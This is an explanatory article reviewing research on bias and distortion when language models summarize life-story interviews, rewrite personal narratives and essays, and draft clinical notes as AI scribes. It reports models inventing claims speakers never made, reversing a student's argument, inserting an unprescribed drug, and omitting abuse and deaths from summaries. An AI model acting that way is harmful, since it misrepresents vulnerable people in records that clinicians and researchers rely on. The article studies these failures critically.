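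The interviewers influenced those answers before any model summarized them. Eight of the nine were white, and Mayukha and colleagues caution that their results largely show how Black participants talk about race to a white person. Even a perfect summary of such a transcript would leave out whatever the speaker chose not to tell the interviewer.

Subbiah and colleagues tested three small open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count roughly measures its size. The researchers prompted each model to write five to seven sentences on how the person interviewed finds meaning in life, followed by a list of core values. Each model summarized each interview five times, to average out random variation.

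The researchers then repeated the process with a single change, as in a counterfactual audit. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the interviewee was a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman.

Even when producing the first set of summaries, models could often have guessed the speaker's race. Mayukha and colleagues found that all 70 of their participants referred to race at least once without being asked, sometimes directly and sometimes through words like "Baptist". About a quarter of those passages were in the chapters answer. The extra sentence may therefore show only part of the models' response to race.

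### What the researchers measured

ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with its source. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. "I was frightened" and "She felt afraid" share no words, so ROUGE would score the pair zero.

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Frightened" and "afraid" would count as a near match.

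Two tools measure emotional and psychological language. The program LIWC counts words in categories such as family, work and leisure. A separate word list rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much strength or control they suggest).

Psychologists have found that stereotypes of social groups differ mainly in how warm and how competent they make the group seem. Subbiah and colleagues scored the language of each text on both qualities.

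The researchers grouped the models' lists of core values into themes, such as resilience or faith, and counted how many summaries contained each theme.

An interview is far longer than its summary, so raw word counts would not be comparable. The researchers used a normalized difference instead. If *t* is the rate of some kind of word in the transcript and *s* is its rate in the summary, then

difference = 2(*s* − *t*) / (*s* + *t*)

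Suppose family words make up 2 percent of an interview and 3 percent of its summary. The difference is 2(3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. A fall from 3 percent to 2 percent gives −0.4, so increases and decreases count equally. The result is always between −2 and 2.

When the words being counted are rare and the summary is short, a single word can change the score a lot. For example, if 0.5 percent of the words in an interview concern leisure, a 150-word summary scores −2 with no leisure words, about 0.3 with one, and about 0.9 with two. Averaging over five summaries and many people smooths this out, but a shift of a few tenths can still amount to less than one word per summary.

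Most of the psychological scores rose from interview to summary for every group, probably because a summary packs more content into fewer words. The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the rises.

### How the summaries differed by group

Word overlap was about the same for all four groups, but the other measures differed between them. The table lists the main statistically significant differences.

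| Measure | Difference between groups | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Higher for white men than for Black men and women | Llama 3B |
| Similarity of meaning | Higher for white men than for white women | Llama 8B |
| Similarity of meaning | Lower for Black men than for every other group | Qwen |
| Dominance | Rose more for Black men | Both Llama models |
| Warmth | Rose more for Black men | All three models |
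| Themes, once the prompt stated race and gender | "Hard work" more common for white men, less for white women | Llama 8B |
| Themes, once the prompt stated race and gender | "Perseverance" less common for Black women | Llama 3B |
| Themes, once the prompt stated race and gender | "Self-awareness" or "growth" less common for Black men | All three models |

Summaries of white men's stories also gained the most in competence and became more positive. Summaries emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. Subbiah and colleagues connect the warmth and competence results to known American stereotypes of Black people and women as warm but less capable. The rise in dominance for Black men fits that explanation poorly, because dominance here means strength and control.

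The last row of the table is the strongest evidence of bias, because it compares summaries of the same interviews and all three models moved in the same direction. But the theme was not identical across models, since the researchers counted a drop in "self-awareness", "personal growth" or "growth". A list of core values is also short, so if a model told that the speaker is a Black man adds a value such as "community", it may drop "growth" to make room. That would change the emphasis but not necessarily reflect a lower opinion of him.

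Results that appeared in only one model deserve less trust. The portraits cover 20 themes for each of four groups and three models, which makes 240 comparisons. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and no correction for multiple tests, a theme would seem to rise in about 12 comparisons and fall in another 12 by chance.

Most of the other rows compare different people's stories, so differences between the groups' summaries may reflect differences in their lives. Black participants' summaries mentioned faith more often, but 43 percent of the Black participants described themselves as very religious, compared with 11 percent of the white ones. A summarizer that mentioned faith equally often for both groups would have misrepresented them. Some groups were also small. Only 27 percent of the 70 Black participants whom Mayukha and colleagues studied, or about 19 people, were men.

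The gap in similarity of meaning may also come partly from the measure. Subbiah and colleagues cite *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) to explain why models might interpret white speakers better, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) treats dialect bias as a continuing problem. But BERTScore also relies on a language model, and *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) found that measures of this kind show more social bias, including by race and gender, than traditional ones. If BERTScore is worse at recognizing paraphrases of text in African American English, an accurate summary of a Black speaker's interview will get a lower score than it deserves.

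White women often scored as low as Black participants, which dialect can't explain. Subbiah and colleagues suspect the models learned from text that overrepresents white men. To find out whether the fault lies in the summaries or the measure, researchers could have speakers of the dialect judge whether the summaries preserved the meaning.

A portrait also doesn't show how large the differences are. A dark green tile means that an attribute rose more for one group than for all three others, and in the theme section a darker color means a lower p-value. Subbiah and colleagues say that many shifts are numerically small and that some of the models may still be "good enough" to use.

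### What the psychologists noticed

Three psychology students rated summaries of eight interviews. They scored each summary from 1 to 4 for accuracy, warmth and how competent the person seemed, and marked any stereotypes.

| Rating | Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Llama 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Accuracy | Llama 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
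| Accuracy | Qwen | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Warmth | Llama 8B | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| Warmth | Llama 3B | 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.21 | 2.38 |
| Warmth | Qwen | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| Competence | Llama 8B | 2.79 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 3.00 |
| Competence | Llama 3B | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| Competence | Qwen | 2.96 | 2.92 | 3.25 | 2.62 |

Summaries of women's stories scored higher than those of men's on every measure with every model. Racial differences varied by model. Llama 8B made white speakers seem much more competent than Black speakers, but Qwen showed almost no racial difference, and Llama 3B's summaries were more accurate for Black speakers.

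Pairs of raters agreed on 58 percent of ratings, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.44. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree.) They agreed 74 percent of the time on whether a rating belonged in the positive or negative half of the scale. With eight interviews, one person's unusually painful history could also move a group's average. The lowest competence rating was for someone "portrayed as struggling/flawed", and an accurate summary of a hard life might receive it.

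The ratings and the word measures overlap less than suggested by Subbiah and colleagues, who think both reveal a similar problem, with more harmful portrayals of Black people and men. The word measures showed that summaries made Black men's language warmer, while the raters judged men's summaries less warm than women's. Both results can be true, because the word measures compare a summary with its interview and the raters judged the summary alone, but for the same reason neither result confirms the other.

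The published percentages fit 24 stereotype ratings for each group and model, so the counts below are rough. Across the three models, raters marked a racial stereotype 12 times, always in a summary of a Black person's story, with nine about women and three about men. They marked a gender stereotype 29 times, at least 15 of them about white men. These ratings give little support to the view that Black men fared worst, but they do suggest that a summarizer can stereotype people in every group.

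In their comments, the raters describe problems that the scores don't reflect. One summary attributed "hatred for white people" to a man who had not said it. A psychologist who read only the summary might describe him that way in her research. Another summary made a different man's whole life about addiction. His addiction was real, so the summary was slanted rather than false.

Other summaries left out or played down terrible events. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but the summary of her story didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the model to avoid the subject. The models consistently left a brother's death out of one person's story, and a summary of another person's story described a father's murder matter-of-factly.

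Nobody knows how common such omissions were, although they were the problem that raters raised most consistently. The researchers had planned to ask about completeness, but they dropped those questions because the raters mistakenly believed that the summaries covered the whole interview. Complaints about missing emotional events were still frequent after the researchers removed comments that didn't apply to the chapters answer.

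The prompt may be partly to blame. It asked how the person finds meaning in life, and a summary limited to seven sentences could reasonably leave out a brother's death as irrelevant to that question. But its relevance depends on what the death meant to the speaker, and she is in a better position to judge that than the summarizer is.

### The pull toward resilience and growth

Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes in the summaries written without a stated race or gender. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the models made events sound more positive than the speakers experienced them. The prompt also encouraged this, because it asked for the speaker's core values, and people tend to answer that with admirable qualities. Comparing these summaries with human ones written to the same prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the model.

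Evidence from fiction suggests that at least some of it does. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the plots of stories by people and by GPT-4:

| Plot | Human stories | GPT-4 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall again | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's stories followed a plot in which the hero gets into trouble and then gets out of it. Human writers also used this plot most often, and GPT-4 exaggerated that preference. The paper suggests that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it pushes models toward a positive, helpful tone.

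Models newer than GPT-4 show related patterns. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories with versions that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from matching prompts. The models' stories tended to have tidy plots with a single thread and to spell out the moral, and their endings depended more on the main character's choices. The human stories jumped around in time more and left characters' decisions more morally ambiguous.

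Summarizing a story differs from inventing one because a summary can be checked against its source. But a summary of a life also needs a plot, and the habits that Russell and colleagues describe would be harmful there. Someone who lost a job when a factory closed and found another when a cousin called may not think of herself as resilient. A plot built around her choices would credit her for the recovery and, by the same logic, blame her for the loss. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that models rewriting personal narratives also add phrases such as "looking back", which can make an unresolved experience sound like a lesson learned.

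Mayukha and colleagues review research that links people's well-being to features of their life stories, including emotional tone and themes of growth. If summaries describe growth in nearly everyone's story, they would distort the portraits of individuals, and psychologists would lose the differences they set out to study.

Models don't make every kind of text more positive. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that news summaries usually reduced negative emotion. It also examined 159 neutral articles whose summaries had become more negative. Those summaries kept the criticism but mostly dropped the context that softened it. The summary that reduced a man's life to addiction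 went wrong in a similar way. One possible explanation for these results is that models move each text toward what is typical of its genre, which for a life story is often recovery, but none of the studies tested this.

### Would a larger model do better?

Raters found the fewest stereotypes in the output of Llama 3B, the smallest of the three models. Subbiah and colleagues infer that more powerful models may learn "more nuanced bias" and that using a larger model may not fix the problem.

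The second claim is a reasonable warning, but there is little evidence for the first. By the same rough counts, raters marked gender stereotypes 8 times for Llama 3B, 10 for Llama 8B and 11 for Qwen, out of 48 ratings each. For racial stereotypes the counts were 2, 5 and 5. The raters were three students who agreed only moderately, and they could have produced differences of that size by changing their minds about a few summaries. Qwen's summaries also had the most gender stereotypes even though Qwen is slightly smaller than Llama 8B, and a different company trained it on different data. Results from three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters can't establish a trend that extends to models many times larger.

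Subbiah and colleagues could not test the leading closed models because of the interviews' privacy terms. People had described abuse, addiction and deaths in their families to researchers who promised to protect them, and using a closed model would have required sending those accounts to a company's servers. The team stored the data locally and ran every model on its own machines.

Those terms don't rule out larger open models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two of the models Russell and colleagues tested on fiction, are available to download. A university with enough hardware could run the same interviews through them without sending the transcripts to anyone.

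## Can a model rewrite a first-person account without changing its voice or meaning?

A summarizer limited to seven sentences has to leave out most of a life story, so the limit explains some of what goes missing. A rewrite can be as long as the original, so if the speaker still comes across differently, lack of space can't be the reason. People also ask models to tidy up letters, complaints and statements before anyone else reads them, and a summarizer may later receive the tidied version as the speaker's own words.

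### Three hundred personal stories

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories in March 2026. The stories included Reddit posts, oral-history transcripts and written recollections, and averaged 244 words. Each model rewrote each story under three instructions, which produced 2,700 rewrites:

- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
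- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."
- "Please rewrite the following story."

Van Nuenen then measured 13 markers of style. The table shows the main ones, with the average change under the first instruction.

| Marker | What it suggests about the narrator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | How close the telling is to speech | −31% |
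| First-person pronouns | How present she is in her own story | −9% |
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but" | Habits of phrasing that she rarely notices | −8% |
| Vocabulary variety | Whether she repeats herself, as speakers do | +53% |
| Word length | How plain or formal her language is | +9% |
| Commas | How she joins her thoughts together | +67% |
| Dashes | How often she interrupts herself | +326% |
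| Emotion words | How openly she names feelings | +14% |

Vocabulary variety here is the average number of words before repetition pushes the share of different words below 72 percent. All three models moved all 13 markers toward polished written prose. For example, when a narrator whose relationship had just ended wrote "I can't stop crying", GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying", which keeps the fact but makes her sound more composed.

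Some of the percentages make the changes look larger than they are. A story with 25 first-person pronouns would lose about two, so the narrator would still be present. The rise in emotion words may partly result from the drop in function words. If function words fell from 55 to 50 percent of a text, the remaining words would rise from 45 to 50 percent, and emotion words would become about a tenth more frequent even if the model added none.

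The rewrites were also harder to trace to their writers. Van Nuenen matched each rewrite to the most similar original, using only word length and letter patterns. The match was correct for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent for guessing. A reader could easily match most of them from the events, but little of each writer's distinctive style remained.

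No human editor rewrote the stories for comparison. A person asked to "improve" them would probably also have expanded contractions and varied the vocabulary, so the results don't show how much of the change is specific to models.

The shared direction may not extend to every kind of editing, either. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, analyzed 273,420 versions of human texts, including Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories, that three open models had edited under 31 prompts. The edited texts had proportionally more function words, the opposite of van Nuenen's result, and their vocabulary was only slightly more varied. One model, GPT-oss 120B, changed some features differently from the other two. The prompts told the models to change 30, 50 or 70 percent of the text, which may have limited their edits. Because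 the two studies used different models, genres and prompts, it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

### Asking for the author's voice

Van Nuenen summarized the change with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change in a marker by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average across the 13 markers was 1.11 when the prompt asked the model to improve the story and 1.16 when it only asked for a rewrite, so the word "improve" did not cause the change. Asking for the author's voice lowered the average to 0.76, a 32 percent reduction. These averages are rough because he used different kinds of standard deviation for different markers.

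The choice of model mattered more than whether the prompt asked it to preserve the author's voice. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.60 without that request, while Claude averaged 0.93 and Gemini 0.97 even with it.

The voice instruction brought contractions back to about their original level, and GPT-5.4 and Claude added a few. The instruction also roughly halved the increases in word length and emotion words. But it barely helped with first-person pronouns and function words, and vocabulary variety still rose by 35 percent.

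Van Nuenen also measured five markers of how narrators relate to their experience. The table gives Cohen's *d* for each.

| Marker | Example | Asked to improve | Asked to keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | "hear", "go" | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First person followed by an action verb | "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Phrases of hindsight | "I now realize" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
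| Abstract nouns | "situation" | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Causal connectives | "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |

The rewritten narrators describe events less from within the moment and more in hindsight. They say what they learned but less often explain why things happened. This matters for anyone whose credibility depends on her reasons, such as the tenant explaining the missing rent. The result for causal connectives is less certain than the others because their use varied more when a model rewrote the same story again. A text can also explain a cause without the word "because".

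Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The table only partly supports this. The instruction almost fully restored the clauses about actions that the models had been removing, but the phrases of hindsight they had been adding remained common. A simpler reading is that the models treated "voice" as informality and vividness, but not as a narrator's way of explaining things.

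Claude's results support that reading. When asked to keep the voice, Claude changed individual stories less on average than when asked only to improve them, but it made the stories more like one another. The spread narrowed on 95 percent of 58 style features, compared with 78 percent with the other prompt. In one story, the narrator is worried about a stranger online and says she likes to keep everyone happy, including strangers. Claude's version adds, "Maybe especially strangers," which sounds personal but is a claim she never made.

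### Essays revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM revisions with human ones. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revise the same first drafts, with and without that feedback.

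The models replaced far more words than the students, who mostly kept their own vocabulary. The models also changed the essays in similar ways, while the students' revisions varied widely. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while the students changed the frequency of most kinds of words by less than 5 percent.

Students' revisions of their own arguments are not an ideal comparison for a model's, because students are entitled to change their minds. One essay on self-driving cars opens with a car crash that injured friends of the writer's roommate, weighs both sides and ends with the writer wary of the technology. In revising it, the student added a thesis against making such cars popular and a paragraph on lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported "careful integration" of the technology. The student's revision changed the argument at least as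 much as the model's did.

### "Minimal" and "grammar" edits

Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even when they asked models for minimal edits, which they describe as necessary corrections only. On a measure of how much the mix of words changed, the students' own revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. With expert feedback, Claude averaged 0.48 for a general revision and 0.57 for a minimal one. However, the published prompt for minimal edits reads, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which a model can follow while rewriting every sentence. The results therefore don't show what models do when asked to make only necessary corrections.

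Such rewrites can still add claims the writer never made. In the essay about the crash, GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version adds the sentence "That accident has haunted me," which a reader would find easy to believe.

The grammar prompt asked for less, telling the models only to "Revise this essay for grammar." Without expert feedback, the models moved the essays by only about 0.01 on one of the study's measures of meaning. With feedback, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved them by 0.03 to 0.04, but that feedback included advice on claims and evidence, so the models effectively received two conflicting requests. The result for grammar alone is much more reassuring than the paper's summary of it.

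Models can still change more than they were asked to. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that LLMs asked to correct grammar, with no limit on their edits, routinely make changes of taste along with necessary corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues also give an example of a grammar edit that changed an argument. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's version reads "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and drops "perhaps". This reverses the comparison, so it no longer supports the student's conclusion.

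### People who let a model write for them

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to write with access to GPT-4o mini and 45 to write without it. About half of those with access used it heavily. The rest avoided it, asked it for information or advice, or had it write only a small part of the text.

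The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays in the group without access had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51 percent. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone were with theirs.

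Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely both to let the model do the writing and to end up with a neutral essay, so the rise in neutral essays doesn't isolate the model's effect. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of offering the model, not of using it heavily.

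### Did the meaning change?

Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting mostly changes form and leaves content in place, but Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it significantly alters meaning. Both rely on sentence embeddings from the same small model, MiniLM-L6-v2.

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. Researchers often compare two vectors, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

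cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Van Nuenen's rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Abdulhai and colleagues instead plotted how far each essay moved in the embedding space and compared this with how far the student's own revision moved it.

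These results are compatible because a rewrite can be much closer to its original than a random story is, but further from it than the author's own revision would have been. The tasks also differed. Van Nuenen's main prompt included an instruction to preserve the meaning, while many of the essay prompts encouraged the models to develop the argument.

Neither measurement isolates meaning, however. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain that an embedding mixes the quality a researcher wants to measure with others, such as topic, style and length. Even if a vector kept these perfectly separate, with meaning in one part (*c*) and everything else in another (*z*), the squared distance between two texts would be

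‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

A large distance could come from either term. If a model makes 86 essays more formal without changing their arguments, the first term is zero, but all the essays still move, probably in a similar direction. Because the essays share a topic, a common change of style would also stand out more in a plot. The plots therefore can't establish that meaning shifted, and repeating the analysis with a second embedding model, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem.

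A small edit can reverse a statement while leaving most of its words alone, and embedding similarity can miss the change. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants that "may be available" had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that said "may very well be available". When one of the sentences was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that change meaning, such as swapping who did something with whom it was done to. In an account of a dispute, that swap could turn "he threatened me" into "I threatened him".

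In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that cosine similarity closely followed how much the wording had changed in a small set of test sentences. But some stronger embedding models could distinguish a reversal of meaning from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original.

The essays' length may have caused another problem. *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post by luciancap001 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes documentation for an embedding model that cuts off text after 256 word pieces by default, or roughly 200 English words. MiniLM-L6-v2 has this limit, and the essay about the crash has about 400 words. Unless the researchers changed the setting or split up the texts, the model would have ignored the endings of many essays, where writers usually state their conclusions.

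High similarity is therefore good evidence that a rewrite still describes the same events, but weak evidence that it makes the same claims about them. The examples are better evidence that meaning can change, because any reader can see that the student's comparison was reversed, whatever the similarity score. But the examples in both papers were chosen to illustrate a point, so nobody knows how often such changes occur. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of rewrites with the originals, claim by claim.

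### From rewriting to summarizing

Some of van Nuenen's markers matter little in a summary, because a third-person summary drops "I" and "my" anyway and few readers expect it to contain contractions. The changes in how narrators explain themselves are more relevant, since a summarizer also has to either keep or drop a "because" and describe either an event or the lesson drawn from it. If models favor hindsight and abstraction in full-length rewrites, they may also do so in summaries, though van Nuenen did not test this. His finding on emotion words seems not to carry over. His rewrites contained more of them, whereas psychologists complained that summaries of life stories glossed over emotional events.

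There is more direct evidence that models change how certain claims sound. Belem and colleagues, who found that models made claims in single sentences sound more certain, also had five models paraphrase, simplify and summarize 500 academic abstracts. Across these tasks, claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. The researchers had only partly checked the method they used to match claims in these longer texts.

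They also told the models to preserve certainty, which is similar to asking them to keep the author's voice. Together with two other instructions, this cut the share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining increases and decreases were about equally common, so they would mostly cancel out in an average. Van Nuenen's result for contractions could hide the same problem, with some narrators gaining contractions they never used and others losing theirs.

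Nobody appears to have repeated van Nuenen's experiment on models released later in 2026. The closest evidence again comes from Belem and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Opus altered the certainty of 56 percent of the findings and Gemini altered 70 percent. Both did better than smaller or earlier models from the same companies, which altered about 75 percent. On radiology reports, larger models were not consistently better.

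Writers sometimes benefit from a change of voice. The tenant might want her letter to the landlord to sound formal because she expects him to take it more seriously. Someone writing in a second language may care more about standard grammar than about keeping her own phrasing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes letting writers choose between a "hold my voice" setting, which keeps suggestions close to their usual style, and one that allows more freedom. Designers would still have to decide which setting should be the default.

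A writer who asks a model for a rewrite can at least read it before she sends it. If the model changes a tenant's "three times I think, maybe four" to "on several occasions", the tenant can change it back. But she may never see the summary if a housing officer asks a model to summarize her statement.

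## What do AI scribes put into care records, and what do they leave out?

Doctors often sign an AI scribe's draft note after the patient has gone home, and the patient rarely reads it first. The scribe recognizes the patient's words, selects some of them, fits them to a template and rephrases them, and her account can change at any of these steps.

### From the microphone to the signed note

Commercial AI scribes differ in detail, but Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes a process that they generally share:

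1. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the conversation. It misses whatever nobody says aloud, such as a wince, a gesture or a diagnosis that the doctor is only considering.
2. Speech recognition software converts the sound into the words it most probably contains, and may also label who said them. If a label is wrong, a doctor's question can become the patient's statement, or her mother's illness can become her own.
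3. An LLM turns the transcript into a draft note, following instructions about the format. It condenses and rearranges what it keeps. It may also record a symptom that the patient denied having, or make a tentative statement sound certain.
4. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and is then responsible for its contents.

Each step uses only the previous step's output, so the LLM works from a transcript and never receives the patient's voice. In an invented example, a man with high blood pressure tells his doctor why he has missed some tablets.

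| Step | His account at that point |
|---|---|
| Speech | "I stopped the tablets about" (a long pause) "two weeks ago? My daughter was in hospital and I couldn't get to the pharmacy." |
| Transcript | "I stopped the tablets about two weeks ago. My daughter was in hospital and I couldn't get to the pharmacy." |
| Draft note | "Patient stopped medication two weeks ago." |
| Signed note | "Nonadherent with medication for two weeks." |

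The software recognized every word correctly, but the transcript left out his hesitation over the date. The draft left out his reason, perhaps because the template has a heading for medication but none for a daughter's illness. The doctor then replaced a plain verb with a word that implies he was at fault. These are changes of framing, meaning what the note includes, what it emphasizes and how it describes things. A better microphone can prevent transcription errors, such as a misheard drug name, but it would not have kept the daughter's illness in this note.

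### How many clinics and councils use AI scribes

In a 2026 survey of 598 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in the UK, 40 percent used AI scribes and another 23 percent had used them in the past, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Those who used them did so in 60 percent of their consultations on average. Many more GPs, 98 percent, have access to a scribe through the software company Accurx, according to the British charity CARE (2026).

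*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) estimates that about 30 percent of physician practices in the United States use AI scribes. Use is much higher at some large institutions. Roughly 70 percent of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco use one, and at the health system Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 physicians used one in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months.

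British social workers use similar tools, usually called AI transcription. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same product in 2025. CARE says 85 authorities use any such tool, which is probably too low, since other companies sell them too. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) notes that these products summarize assessment meetings into standardized templates, so the authority's headings shape what the tool extracts.

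An authority that has bought a tool may still have many staff who don't use it. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, trained 1,100 social work staff and had about 300 regular users nine or ten months later. Its service director, Stephen Morgan, gave these figures in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

Councils mainly want AI scribes to save time. In November 2026, the British government published its first guidance on AI across children's and adult social care in England. The announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), cites a pilot in Swindon that cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5.

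### Misheard words and invented ones

A medical summary wrongly told a patient in England that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test had found none, but an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from the result "null demyelination". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes the case in its report on a warning from Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and a third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

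Speech recognition caused such errors before LLMs wrote notes. Topaz and colleagues mention an older dictation system that turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In the demyelination case, either the speech recognition or the LLM could have dropped the word "null". A clinic would need the transcript to find out which one to fix.

In another case, a doctor did check the transcript. In BJGP Life's *The double edged sword AI scribes in an overstretched NHS*, a GP describes a draft note that recorded advice to "continue their Prozac". The doctor had never prescribed Prozac, and neither the consultation nor the transcript mentioned it, so the LLM must have added it while drafting. The GP's account contradicts The Next Web, which appears to include the same incident but concludes that people in these cases were misled only by real sentences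 that came out slightly wrong, and never by a hallucinated fact.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories that members of the public sent in. One patient, who was also a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary, and staff said it was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, said the AI notes did not match "my recollection of events or what I intended to say". This complaint may be about framing as much as accuracy, and it is harder to prove because the patient can't point to a test result that contradicts the note.

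People who send in stories are not a representative sample. One of them praised a clinic letter as more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes or clinicians make more mistakes.

Published error rates vary widely. Medical Economics describes a pilot from the summer of 2024 in which physicians reviewed 356 AI notes. They found omissions in 18 percent, hallucinations in 11.5 percent and accidental inclusions in 9.3 percent, but judged 94.7 percent of the notes free of significant errors. Kuhn cites a study that found at least one error in 70 percent of drafts. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error and who decides whether it is significant. In the invented example, a physician might consider the omission of the daughter trivial, while the patient might think she was the most important part of his answer.

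Omissions are the most common error in several studies. Kuhn describes a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions made up about three quarters of all errors. He points out that they are harder to notice than insertions, because a fluent draft gives no sign that anything is missing.

Most transcription errors did not reach the note in a test cited in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per note, and 19.5 percent of these, or about 2.7 per note, carried over. The LLM presumably corrected some of the others from context and left out the rest. Zhou and colleagues' own study is about the last step, when a clinician edits the draft.

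### What clinicians changed in 66,297 drafts

Between late 2023 and mid-2025, the University of California, Irvine's health system piloted two commercial AI scribes in its outpatient clinics. Zhou and colleagues compared the AI draft of each note section with the version the clinician signed. They searched both versions for 251 words and phrases from published lists of stigmatizing language, such as "refused", "drunk" and "poor historian".

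| Where a listed term appeared | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In neither version | 48,016 | 72.4% |
| In both versions | 11,836 | 17.9% |
| Only in the clinician's version | 4,074 | 6.1% |
| Only in the AI draft | 2,371 | 3.6% |

Listed terms appeared in 14,207 of the AI-drafted sections (21.4 percent) before editing and 15,910 (24.0 percent) after. Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing can add more stigmatizing language to medical records than it removes.

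Their lists of individual terms make that conclusion look less certain. The next table shows how often clinicians added or removed some of the most common terms.

| Term | Times added | Times removed |
|---|---|---|
| "states" | 1,176 | 67 |
| "apparently" | 853 | 8 at most |
| "control" | 831 | 1,101 |
| "declined" | 593 | 229 |
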